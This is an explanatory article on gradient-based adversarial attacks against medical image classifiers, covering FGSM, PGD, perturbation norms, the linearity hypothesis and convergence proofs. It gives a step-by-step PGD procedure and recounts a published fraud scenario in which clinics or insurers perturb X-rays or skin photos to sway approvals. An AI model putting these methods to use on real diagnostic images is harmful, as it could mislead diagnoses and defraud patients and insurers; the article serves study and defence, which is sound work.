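# Gradient-based and optimisation-based adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers

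## Diagnostic image models and what an adversarial image is

A diagnostic image classifier is a model that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Nearly all recent ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on thousands of images with known diagnoses. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that such a model misclassifies it, often with high confidence, even though its medical content stays the same. A radiologist would read the image the same way before and after the change.

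Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. Researchers first described them formally in 2004, in work on how spammers got messages past filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the modern research on images and coined the name "adversarial examples". In one of its tests, on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, calculated changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a quick way to compute such changes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep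 Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) extended this research to medicine.

### From pixels to a loss, and back to the pixels

To a computer, a greyscale X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. Call the whole list x. The network passes x through its layers and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write out the remaining steps for medical classifiers, and they are the same as for any other image classifier. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

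pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The loss L measures how bad that answer is, given the true class y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. For example, if an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the network gives "collapsed lung" a logit of 2 and "healthy" a logit of 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.13. If the two logits were swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

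Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. To find out which way to adjust each weight, the software uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss backwards, layer by layer. Each layer's derivatives come from those of the layer after it. Nothing forces the calculation to stop at the first layer of weights. One more application of the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, the input gradient:

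∂L/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) · (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

For cross-entropy with softmax, the first factor is pₖ − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class. In the example, this factor is −0.12 for "collapsed lung" and +0.12 for "healthy". Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the "collapsed lung" logit by 3 per unit of brightness and lowers the "healthy" logit by 1. The pixel's input gradient is then −0.12 × 3 + 0.12 × (−1), or about −0.48, so darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.005. This increase is small, but an attack can change all 150,528 values at once, each in the direction that raises the loss.

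Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack uses the same kind of optimisation to raise the loss, but it adjusts an image's pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

### The definition as a constrained problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the adversarial image and the original. The standard definition, which Ma and colleagues use for medical images and Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, repeat in slightly more general form in a recent survey, is an optimisation problem with a limit on size:

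maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation. In practice, every pixel of x + δ must also stay within the valid brightness range.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong class in advance and looked for the smallest δ that produces it, keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. This minimum-perturbation version estimates how far the nearest failure lies from the image, while the fixed-budget version tests whether the model fails within a given distance. Solving either problem exactly for a neural network takes a lot of computation, so every published attack is an approximation, and a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial image exists.

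Three norms appear in the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L0 is the number of values changed, and is usually called a norm although strictly it isn't one. The following example shows all three for a three-pixel image with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation δ | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
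|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.01, 0) | 0.02 | 0.022 | 2 |
| (0.02, 0.02, −0.02) | 0.02 | 0.035 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

The first two perturbations have equal L∞ norms, and the third has an L∞ norm fifteen times larger but the smallest L0 norm. The L2 norm also grows with the number of pixels. Changing each of 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9, so L2 budgets from images of different sizes are not comparable without a correction. Szegedy and colleagues corrected for size by dividing the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the square root.

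Most medical studies use the L∞ norm. Ma and colleagues justify this choice by its consistency with human perception, but the two agree only roughly. Rotating a photograph of a mole by a few degrees changes thousands of pixels by large amounts without changing the mole. Changing a handful of pixels, on the other hand, could conceivably erase a very small lesion and so alter the medical content. The norm is a convenient stand-in for "a clinician would see no difference", so somebody still has to look at the images. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, and the first authors judged by eye how subtle the perturbations appeared.

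The size of a budget also depends on the intensity scale, which varies between papers. Some software stores pixel values from 0 to 255, while other software rescales them to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. Budgets can be compared by dividing each by the width of its scale. A budget of 0.02 is 1% of the range, or 2.55/255, on a scale from −1 to 1, because that scale is 2 wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 2% of the range, or 5.1/255. Finlayson and colleagues used ε = 0.02 without naming the scale, so their budget could be either. Guo and colleagues show a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98% confidence but misclassifies after an FGSM perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel.

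The definition excludes images whose content someone has altered, for example by painting a tumour in or out, which Bortsova and colleagues treat separately. A model may correctly classify what such an image shows, even though the image is false. They considered adversarial perturbations the more likely threat, partly because convincing alterations were hard to make in 2020. That reason has since weakened. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) describes a multi-centre study in which neither radiologists nor advanced AI models could reliably tell generated X-rays from real ones.

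### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. With two classes, such as "melanoma" and "benign", there is only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same. The distinction matters for models with more classes, such as one that grades diabetic eye disease in several steps. Shifting the model's answer to the next grade may be much easier than shifting it from the worst grade to "healthy".

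Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and computes the input gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the weights, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and then try the result on the attacked model. Authors often call this a black-box attack, though that term also covers methods that send many queries to the attacked model and use its outputs to guide the attack. Attackers also commonly have partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the same public training data, but not the weights.

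"Black-box" experiments can give the attacker more information than an outsider would usually have. Finlayson and colleagues trained their surrogate models independently but gave them the same architecture as the attacked models. Bortsova and colleagues point out that all earlier medical transfer studies, including Finlayson's, also assumed that the surrogate and attacked models had the same training data.

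### The images and the measures

Four kinds of image recur in the experiments. Retinal photographs show the back of the eye, and the usual task is to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) serious enough for referral. Chest X-rays come mostly from large public collections with labels for about a dozen findings. Dermoscopy images are magnified photographs of the skin, and the task is to determine whether a mole is a melanoma. Histopathology images show stained tissue under a microscope. Bortsova and colleagues used images of lymph node sections, and the task was to detect whether breast cancer had spread to the nodes.

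Finlayson and colleagues built one classifier for each of the first three. They started from ResNet-50, a standard network trained on everyday photographs, and continued its training on public medical data. On unchanged test images, the retinal model was 91.0% accurate, the chest model (collapsed lung versus no finding) 94.9% and the skin model 87.6%.

Accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly, and it can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In one of the controls in the same study, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches of ordinary X-rays onto their chest images, and accuracy stayed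 at 92.1% while AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. A model can produce this result by classifying almost every image as healthy when most of the test set is healthy.

Under attack, AUC can drop well below 0.5 because the attacker knows the true labels and pushes each image towards the wrong class. The model then ranks patients backwards, but reversing its output would not help diagnose ordinary patients, whose images have not been altered.

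Attack success rate is the least standardised of the measures. Guo and colleagues define it as the number of successful adversarial images divided by the number of all adversarial images. Taken literally, that formula counts the model's existing mistakes as successes for the attack. The skin classifier above was wrong on 12.4% of unchanged images, so a perturbation of zero would have a success rate of 12.4%. Suppose the model gets 876 of 1,000 images right, and an attack leaves 438 of those right and the other 562 images wrong. The literal formula gives a success rate of 56%. Counting only the images that were right to begin with gives 50%, which measures the attack's effect. For weak attacks on mediocre models, the difference between the two rates can account for most of the reported success rate.

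### The argument about fraud, and what it assumed

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated form of FGSM, and the white-box version reduced all three classifiers to 0% accuracy. Similar results already existed for everyday photographs. The paper's new contribution was its argument that somebody in health care might want to carry out such an attack.

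They begin with the financial motive for an attack. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. If insurers required an algorithm's confirmation before paying for a procedure, a dishonest dermatologist could perturb pictures of harmless moles until the algorithm confirmed melanoma. An insurer required to pay for eye surgery after a positive reading could perturb mildly positive images until they came out negative, and a drug company could similarly perturb the scans that measure a trial's outcome.

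Finlayson and colleagues argue that an attacker who sent in another patient's picture could be caught, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could check whether a picture belongs to the patient or has been submitted before. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass that check. If the case is also a borderline one on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer would have little reason to object.

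The argument assumes that the attacker can change the digital file after capture and before the model receives it. Finlayson and colleagues state that PGD needs access to the specific images going into the model. In most of their scenarios this takes no break-in, because the attacker is the clinic, company or insurer that handles the images anyway. A white-box attack also needs the model's weights, and a transfer attack needs a sufficiently similar surrogate. The argument also assumes that nobody checks whether the file has changed. Finlayson and colleagues recommend storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, which would expose any later change to its pixels.

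They also labelled every scenario hypothetical. A year later, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) shifted the emphasis from images to billing codes, where insurers were already using machine learning and providers were already adjusting what they submitted. Finlayson was franker still in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), and reported finding no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Finlayson considered adversarial attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about medical machine learning, and ranked them behind problems such as models that fail on new patient populations. Finlayson also raised what is probably the best objection to the fraud scenario, which is that a clinic that wants a particular answer can photograph a mole several times and send the most favourable picture, with no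 gradients and much less legal risk. The motive therefore seems real, but acting on it may not require the methods in this literature.

There appears to be no well-documented case of an adversarial image in clinical use. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said much the same of adversarial examples in general. Later studies also examine what is possible. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, still describe radiology systems as vulnerable to changes that radiologists may not notice, and *No Evidence of Disease* extends this research to models that write whole reports on chest CT scans. In May 2026 an anonymous web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claimed that someone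 had perturbed chest X-rays at an English hospital trust, but it names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no confirmation from a hospital, a regulator or the press is known.

It is less clear how reassuring the lack of cases should be. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 analysis of attacks on training data, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections and "not documented incidents". They add that regulators rarely require tests of adversarial robustness. A hospital that neither runs such tests nor checks its image files for changes would be unlikely to notice an attack.

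## One gradient step and the linearity argument

FGSM approximately solves the fixed-budget problem of maximising the loss within the budget ε. It replaces the loss with a linear approximation, solves that easier problem exactly, and applies the solution to the real network. This takes one forward and one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM together with a theory of why it works, but the theory has held up less well than the method.

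### The best perturbation for a linear approximation

Write g for the input gradient at the original image x. For a small enough perturbation, calculus gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. The problem therefore splits into one small problem per pixel. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Putting the pixels back together gives FGSM:

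δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted rise in the loss of ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

The attack clips pixel values that would go past black or white. The result is still the best perturbation for the linear approximation, because each pixel can be optimised separately. To aim for a particular wrong class, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss for that class and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it.

Under an L2 budget the pixels draw on a shared total, and the answer changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and the two are equal only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore

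δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₂

An L2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, while the sign step changes pixels with tiny and large gradients by the same amount. Suppose three pixels have gradients of −0.48, 0.12 and 0.05, and ε is 0.01. The sign step changes them by −0.01, +0.01 and +0.01, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.0065. An L2 step of the same Euclidean length changes them by about −0.017, +0.004 and +0.002, for a predicted rise of 0.0086. The L2 step has the larger predicted rise, but its change to the first pixel exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.01.

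### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why the sign step is so effective. The classifier's score, w·x, is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixels. As n grows, the perturbation's L∞ norm stays at ε, but its effect on the score increases.

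For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, n is 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the aligned perturbation changes the score by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average change is then zero, and the typical change is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one changes the score √n times as much, which is about 388 times here.

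For the earlier X-ray, the score is the "collapsed lung" logit minus the "healthy" logit, which is 2. The aligned perturbation can lower this score to −3.9, cutting the probability of a collapsed lung from 88% to 2%, while random signs leave it at 88%. Random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

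A linear classifier is fragile when its scores on real images are small compared with the change that an aligned perturbation can cause, so the example does not show that large images are fragile just because they are large. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) summarises two objections from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, who constructed a linear classifier without adversarial examples and showed that the effect need not grow with the number of inputs. Simple arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose someone doubles each side of an image by repeating its pixels and keeps all the weights at their old size. The perturbation now changes the score by four times as much, but the score of the unaltered image is also four times as large, so the perturbation is no more likely to change the answer.

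### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are too linear to resist the perturbation that works on a linear score. The usual explanation for adversarial images in 2014 was instead that networks are extremely non-linear, and that these images lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, which training never reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

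The main evidence for the linearity argument in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" was that FGSM worked. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on nonlinear networks, with an error rate of 89.4% on digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%, and 87.15% on small colour photographs. The digit budget was large, at about 64/255 of the intensity range, so people can see the change but can still read the digits. For a large photograph classifier, the paper gives a single example, in which the change to each pixel matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

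These results fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. A successful attack shows that the loss is higher after the step than before it, which can also happen when the loss is strongly curved.

### Proofs for networks with random weights

Mathematicians have since proved a version of the hypothesis for networks with random weights, which is the state of a network before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. They drew the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution and scaled the input so that its Euclidean length is √d, where d is the number of inputs. If the activation function (the non-linear function that follows a layer's weighted sums) is smooth, three things hold with high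 probability:

- The output f(x) is of order 1.
- The gradient of f has a length of order 1.
- Moving the input a distance R changes the gradient by only about R/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

A step of a few units along or against the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of f, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. The input has length √d, so the step is tiny in comparison. With 150,528 inputs, one unit is 1/388 of the length of the image. If the image has a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, one unit is a root-mean-square change of about a third of a grey level (1/255 of the range). In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, the step changed the sign of f in all 10,000 random cases once the input dimension and the hidden-layer width were both larger than about 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, although these had to be wider.

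The theorem depends on the fact that, in high dimensions, a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed image. The image's score is therefore small, and a short step along the weight vector can change its sign.

Three later papers extend the result. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the limit on width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

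| Proof | Type of network | Limits on its shape | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | Smooth or ReLU |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Several fully connected layers | Fixed depth; no layer far narrower than the rest | ReLU |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more fully connected hidden layers | None on width | Almost any |
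| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Fixed depth; width may not grow much from layer to layer | Smooth, which excludes ReLU |

None of the four results covers diagnostic networks such as the ResNet-50 classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues attacked. Those classifiers are convolutional and use ReLU, and none of the papers proves that one step suffices for that combination. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) does cover random convolutional networks with ReLU, but it proves only that adversarial examples exist, not that a gradient step finds them. The theorem by Bartlett and colleagues is also limited by depth, because its constants grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also prove that a sufficiently deep random network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attack can barely change the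 output.

The proofs also use the L2 step along the gradient instead of the sign step, but this difference is probably minor. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random network looks much like a list of independent Gaussian numbers. For such a list, a sign step of equal length achieves about 80% of the L2 step's predicted gain.

The serious gap in the argument from random networks is that training fits the weights to the data, so there is no reason to expect them to be almost perpendicular to real images. Vardi (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, notes that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones. The paper proves that in some settings, training a ReLU network with one hidden layer leads to a fragile network even though a robust one with the same training accuracy exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) adds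 that in such networks the same perturbation can flip the predictions for many inputs. These theorems are closer to practice, but according to Montanari and Wu, Vardi's result needs a training set no larger than about √d, where d is the input dimension. For a standard colour image that is 388 pictures, while diagnostic models train on thousands.

### Measurements on trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Two sets of measurements suggest that they mostly do not.

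Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to test this exactly. A ReLU network's output is a linear function of the pixels as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, so the network is made up of linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur worked layer by layer along the straight line between a test image and its FGSM version, solving for every point where a unit switches. This gave them every linear piece between the two images. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

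The line between the two images crossed many pieces, whereas under strict linearity both images would lie in the same piece. The line also usually crossed more pieces per unit of distance than a line in a random direction. For normally trained networks on one of the two image collections, the median ratio of these two rates was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so the difference was absent or reversed for roughly a quarter of the images.

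Counting pieces is a crude test of linearity, because a line with a thousand tiny bends can still be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the hypothesis does not require strict linearity, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in all the pieces along the way. The average error was above 250%, which is strong evidence against near-linearity in these networks, though they were much smaller than a diagnostic model.

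Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured larger networks, including ResNet-50, on 1,000 everyday photographs. They changed each photograph by increasing amounts and recorded when the network's internal features first departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. In random directions, the median root-mean-square change at which this happened was between 0.12 and 0.16 grey levels for three standard classifiers. FGSM with ε = 1/255 changes almost every pixel by a full grey level, six to eight times as much. The linear range was even shorter in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. For ResNet-50, the median there was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest change they measured.

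Before training, the linear range of the same three designs was 13.2 grey levels for one, 6.9 for another and 0.26 for ResNet-50. Training shortened it by a factor of more than 40 in the first two and by a factor of less than 2 in ResNet-50. Near-linearity at random weights is evidently a poor guide to how a network behaves after training.

### Why the step still works

FGSM does not need a linear model. The exact change in the loss is the slope along the step, averaged from start to finish:

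L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ gᵢ(x + tδ) δᵢ dt

In a linear model, the slope stays constant along the step. For the attack to succeed, the average slope only has to be positive and large enough to change the class, so the slope can fall, fluctuate or even turn negative for part of the way. The gradient's components in other directions can also change a great deal without affecting the result, so a 250% error in the whole gradient is compatible with a successful attack. Montanari and Wu use a similar idea in their proof, which needs near-linearity only along the gradient, not everywhere around the image.

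The closest measurement of this comes from a different method, ODIN, which detects photographs unlike the training data. ODIN takes one sign step meant to raise the model's confidence in its answer. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared the effect of that step with the linear prediction in four classifiers. The effect had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of images, but its median size was only 31% to 64% of the prediction.

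The same percentages are less certain to apply to FGSM. ODIN's step was 0.357 grey levels, about a third of the smallest common budget, and it raised the model's confidence, whereas FGSM usually lowers it. This difference in direction could matter if the loss curves upwards around an image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that it tends to do so after some training. If so, a step that raises the loss raises it by at least as much as the linear prediction, while a step that lowers the loss lowers it by less than predicted. However, Szymkowiak and colleagues also found that the network's features moved less than predicted when they averaged over steps in both directions, so FGSM probably has less effect than the linear prediction in many cases too.

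A shortfall this large can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the X-ray example, the score started at 2 and the linear approximation predicted a drop of 5.9. If the actual drop were 64% of that, the score would fall to −1.8 and the model would classify the X-ray as healthy. If it were 31%, the score would fall only to 0.2, and the model would still predict a collapsed lung, with a probability of 54%.

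The size of the gradient seems to explain vulnerability better than linearity does. The predicted rise in the loss, ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, depends on how steep the loss is, and a steep curved function can be easier to attack than a shallow linear one. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network is more linear. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, so they were more linear yet more robust. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in ResNet-50 models trained against L2 attacks, the linear range barely changed as the training budget grew, while the predicted response to a random perturbation became about 40 times smaller.

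The gradient at the original image is a reliable guide to the loss only near that image, so a larger ε does not guarantee a higher loss. The usual remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as PGD does.

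## Projected gradient descent

Each short step in projected gradient descent (PGD) starts where the last one ended, so the perturbation can end up outside the budget. When it does, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is called a projection. Cevher (2023) points out in *Mathematics of Data* that "descent" is a misnomer because the attack raises the loss.

The extra steps help most where FGSM overshoots. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, attacked a standard photograph classifier on 50,000 images. FGSM halved its accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but raising the budget to 32/255 barely reduced accuracy further. Repeating the FGSM step lowered accuracy more than a single step at every budget below 48/255.

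*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a wider gap still. One of its networks correctly classified 92.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced this accuracy to 27.5% and seven steps of PGD reduced it to 1.2%. Another network, trained on FGSM images, correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 0% of PGD images. It had learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, so its FGSM accuracy did not indicate its robustness.

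### The algorithm

A PGD attack on an image x with true class y runs as follows.

1. Draw each component of the perturbation δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the perturbed image x + δ, not at the original.
3. Add a fixed amount α, the step size, to each pixel with a positive gradient, and subtract α from each pixel with a negative one.
4. Project δ back onto the budget.
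5. Clip any pixel of x + δ that has gone past black or white.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Restart from a new random δ, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the class.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. For the L∞ norm, it cuts each component off at the limit, and for the L2 norm, it shortens the whole perturbation if it is too long:

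L∞: Π(δ)ᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

L2: Π(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

If δ = (0.03, 0.01, 0) and ε = 0.02, the L∞ projection gives (0.02, 0.01, 0), which changes the direction of δ. The L2 projection keeps the direction because it multiplies every component by 0.63, giving (0.019, 0.006, 0). An L2 attack usually also replaces the sign of the gradient in the update with the gradient divided by its length, as in the one-step L2 method.

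Under an L∞ budget, steps 4 and 5 together confine each pixel to one interval. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel with value 2 and a budget of 4 can take any value from 0 to 6. Under an L2 budget, shortening the perturbation and then clipping also satisfies both limits, because clipping only moves a pixel closer to its original value. But the result is not always the nearest allowed point, so this common shortcut is not an exact projection.

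Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method uses the same update as PGD but starts from the unaltered image and runs once. They moved each pixel by one grey level per step and took 10 steps for a budget of 8/255, which is enough to reach its edge. Mądry and colleagues described this method as essentially PGD, and added the random start and the restarts. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) also gives the restarts as the difference. Other authors use the names more loosely, so a "PGD" result may come from a single run that began at the original image.

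The signed step differs from textbook projected gradient ascent, which adds a multiple of the gradient itself. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 1 in arbitrary units, and the loss, measured from its value at the original image, is

L(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ + δ₂ − 1.5·δ₁δ₂

Raising either pixel alone raises the loss, but raising both brings in the negative product. The gradient is (1 − 1.5δ₂, 1 − 1.5δ₁).

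The gradient at the original image is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2 there, but the actual loss is 0.5. The gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.5, −0.5), so the step went too far in both pixels.

PGD with a step size of 0.25 and a random start at (0.5, −0.2) goes as follows.

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.45 |
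| 1 | (1.3, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.05) | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.925, −0.125) | (1, −0.2) | 1.10 |
| 3 | (1.3, −0.5) | (1, −0.45) | 1.23 |
| 4 | (1.675, −0.5) | (1, −0.7) | 1.35 |
| 5 | (2.05, −0.5) | (1, −0.95) | 1.48 |
| 6 | (2.425, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 1.50 |

After the first step, δ₁ is above 2/3, so the gradient with respect to the second pixel turns negative and PGD starts to lower that pixel. From step 3 onwards, the projection holds the first pixel at 1. The attack ends at (1, −1), where the loss is 1.5, the highest value in the square, tied with (−1, 1).

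If PGD starts from zero, both pixels have the same gradient and move together, through (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75). Both gradients are negative there, so the next step returns to (0.5, 0.5). The attack then alternates between these two points forever, with losses of 0.63 and 0.66. Between them is a saddle point at (2/3, 2/3), where the gradient is zero and the loss falls if the pixels move together but rises if they move apart. Changing the step size doesn't help, because two pixels with equal values always receive equal steps. A random start almost always makes the values unequal.

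Even with unequal values, an attack with a step size of 0.25 is trapped if both pixels cross 2/3 on the same step, which happens for about 12% of the starting points in the square. Two independent starts both fail about 1.4% of the time. Halving the step size cuts the share of trapped starts to about 6%.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Convergence proofs for projected gradient methods concern stationary points, from which a projected step leads nowhere new. The gradient need not be zero at such a point. At (1, −1) in the example it is (2.5, −0.5), but it points out of the square, and the projection undoes any step in that direction. A measure of how far δ is from being stationary is the gradient mapping,

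G(δ) = ( Π(δ + αg) − δ ) / α

where g is the gradient at δ. Cevher (2021), in *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists the known rates. For a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the bound on the squared length of G shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. A hundred times as many steps therefore reduce the bound on the length itself tenfold.

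Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, study an idealised PGD with infinitely small steps. The loss never falls along its path, but the path can end at a saddle point as well as at a maximum. Cevher cites a proof that ordinary gradient descent without a budget avoids the kind of saddle point in the example from almost all starting points. In the example, steps along the gradient itself also eventually move away from the saddle point at (2/3, 2/3) from any start with unequal pixel values.

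These results do not cover the commonly used attack, for two reasons. First, it takes signed steps of a fixed size, which need not converge, as the 12% of trapped starts show. Second, it usually runs on ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off, so the loss is not smooth. In 2021, Cevher's list had only a question mark for noisy gradients on losses that are neither smooth nor convex. Even where the proofs apply, they guarantee a stationary point, not the highest loss within the budget.

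### The min–max formulation and Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues treated the attack as one half of a larger problem, which is to find weights θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximisation by running the PGD attack on each training image, then carries out the outer minimisation by updating the weights on the perturbed images. If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class.

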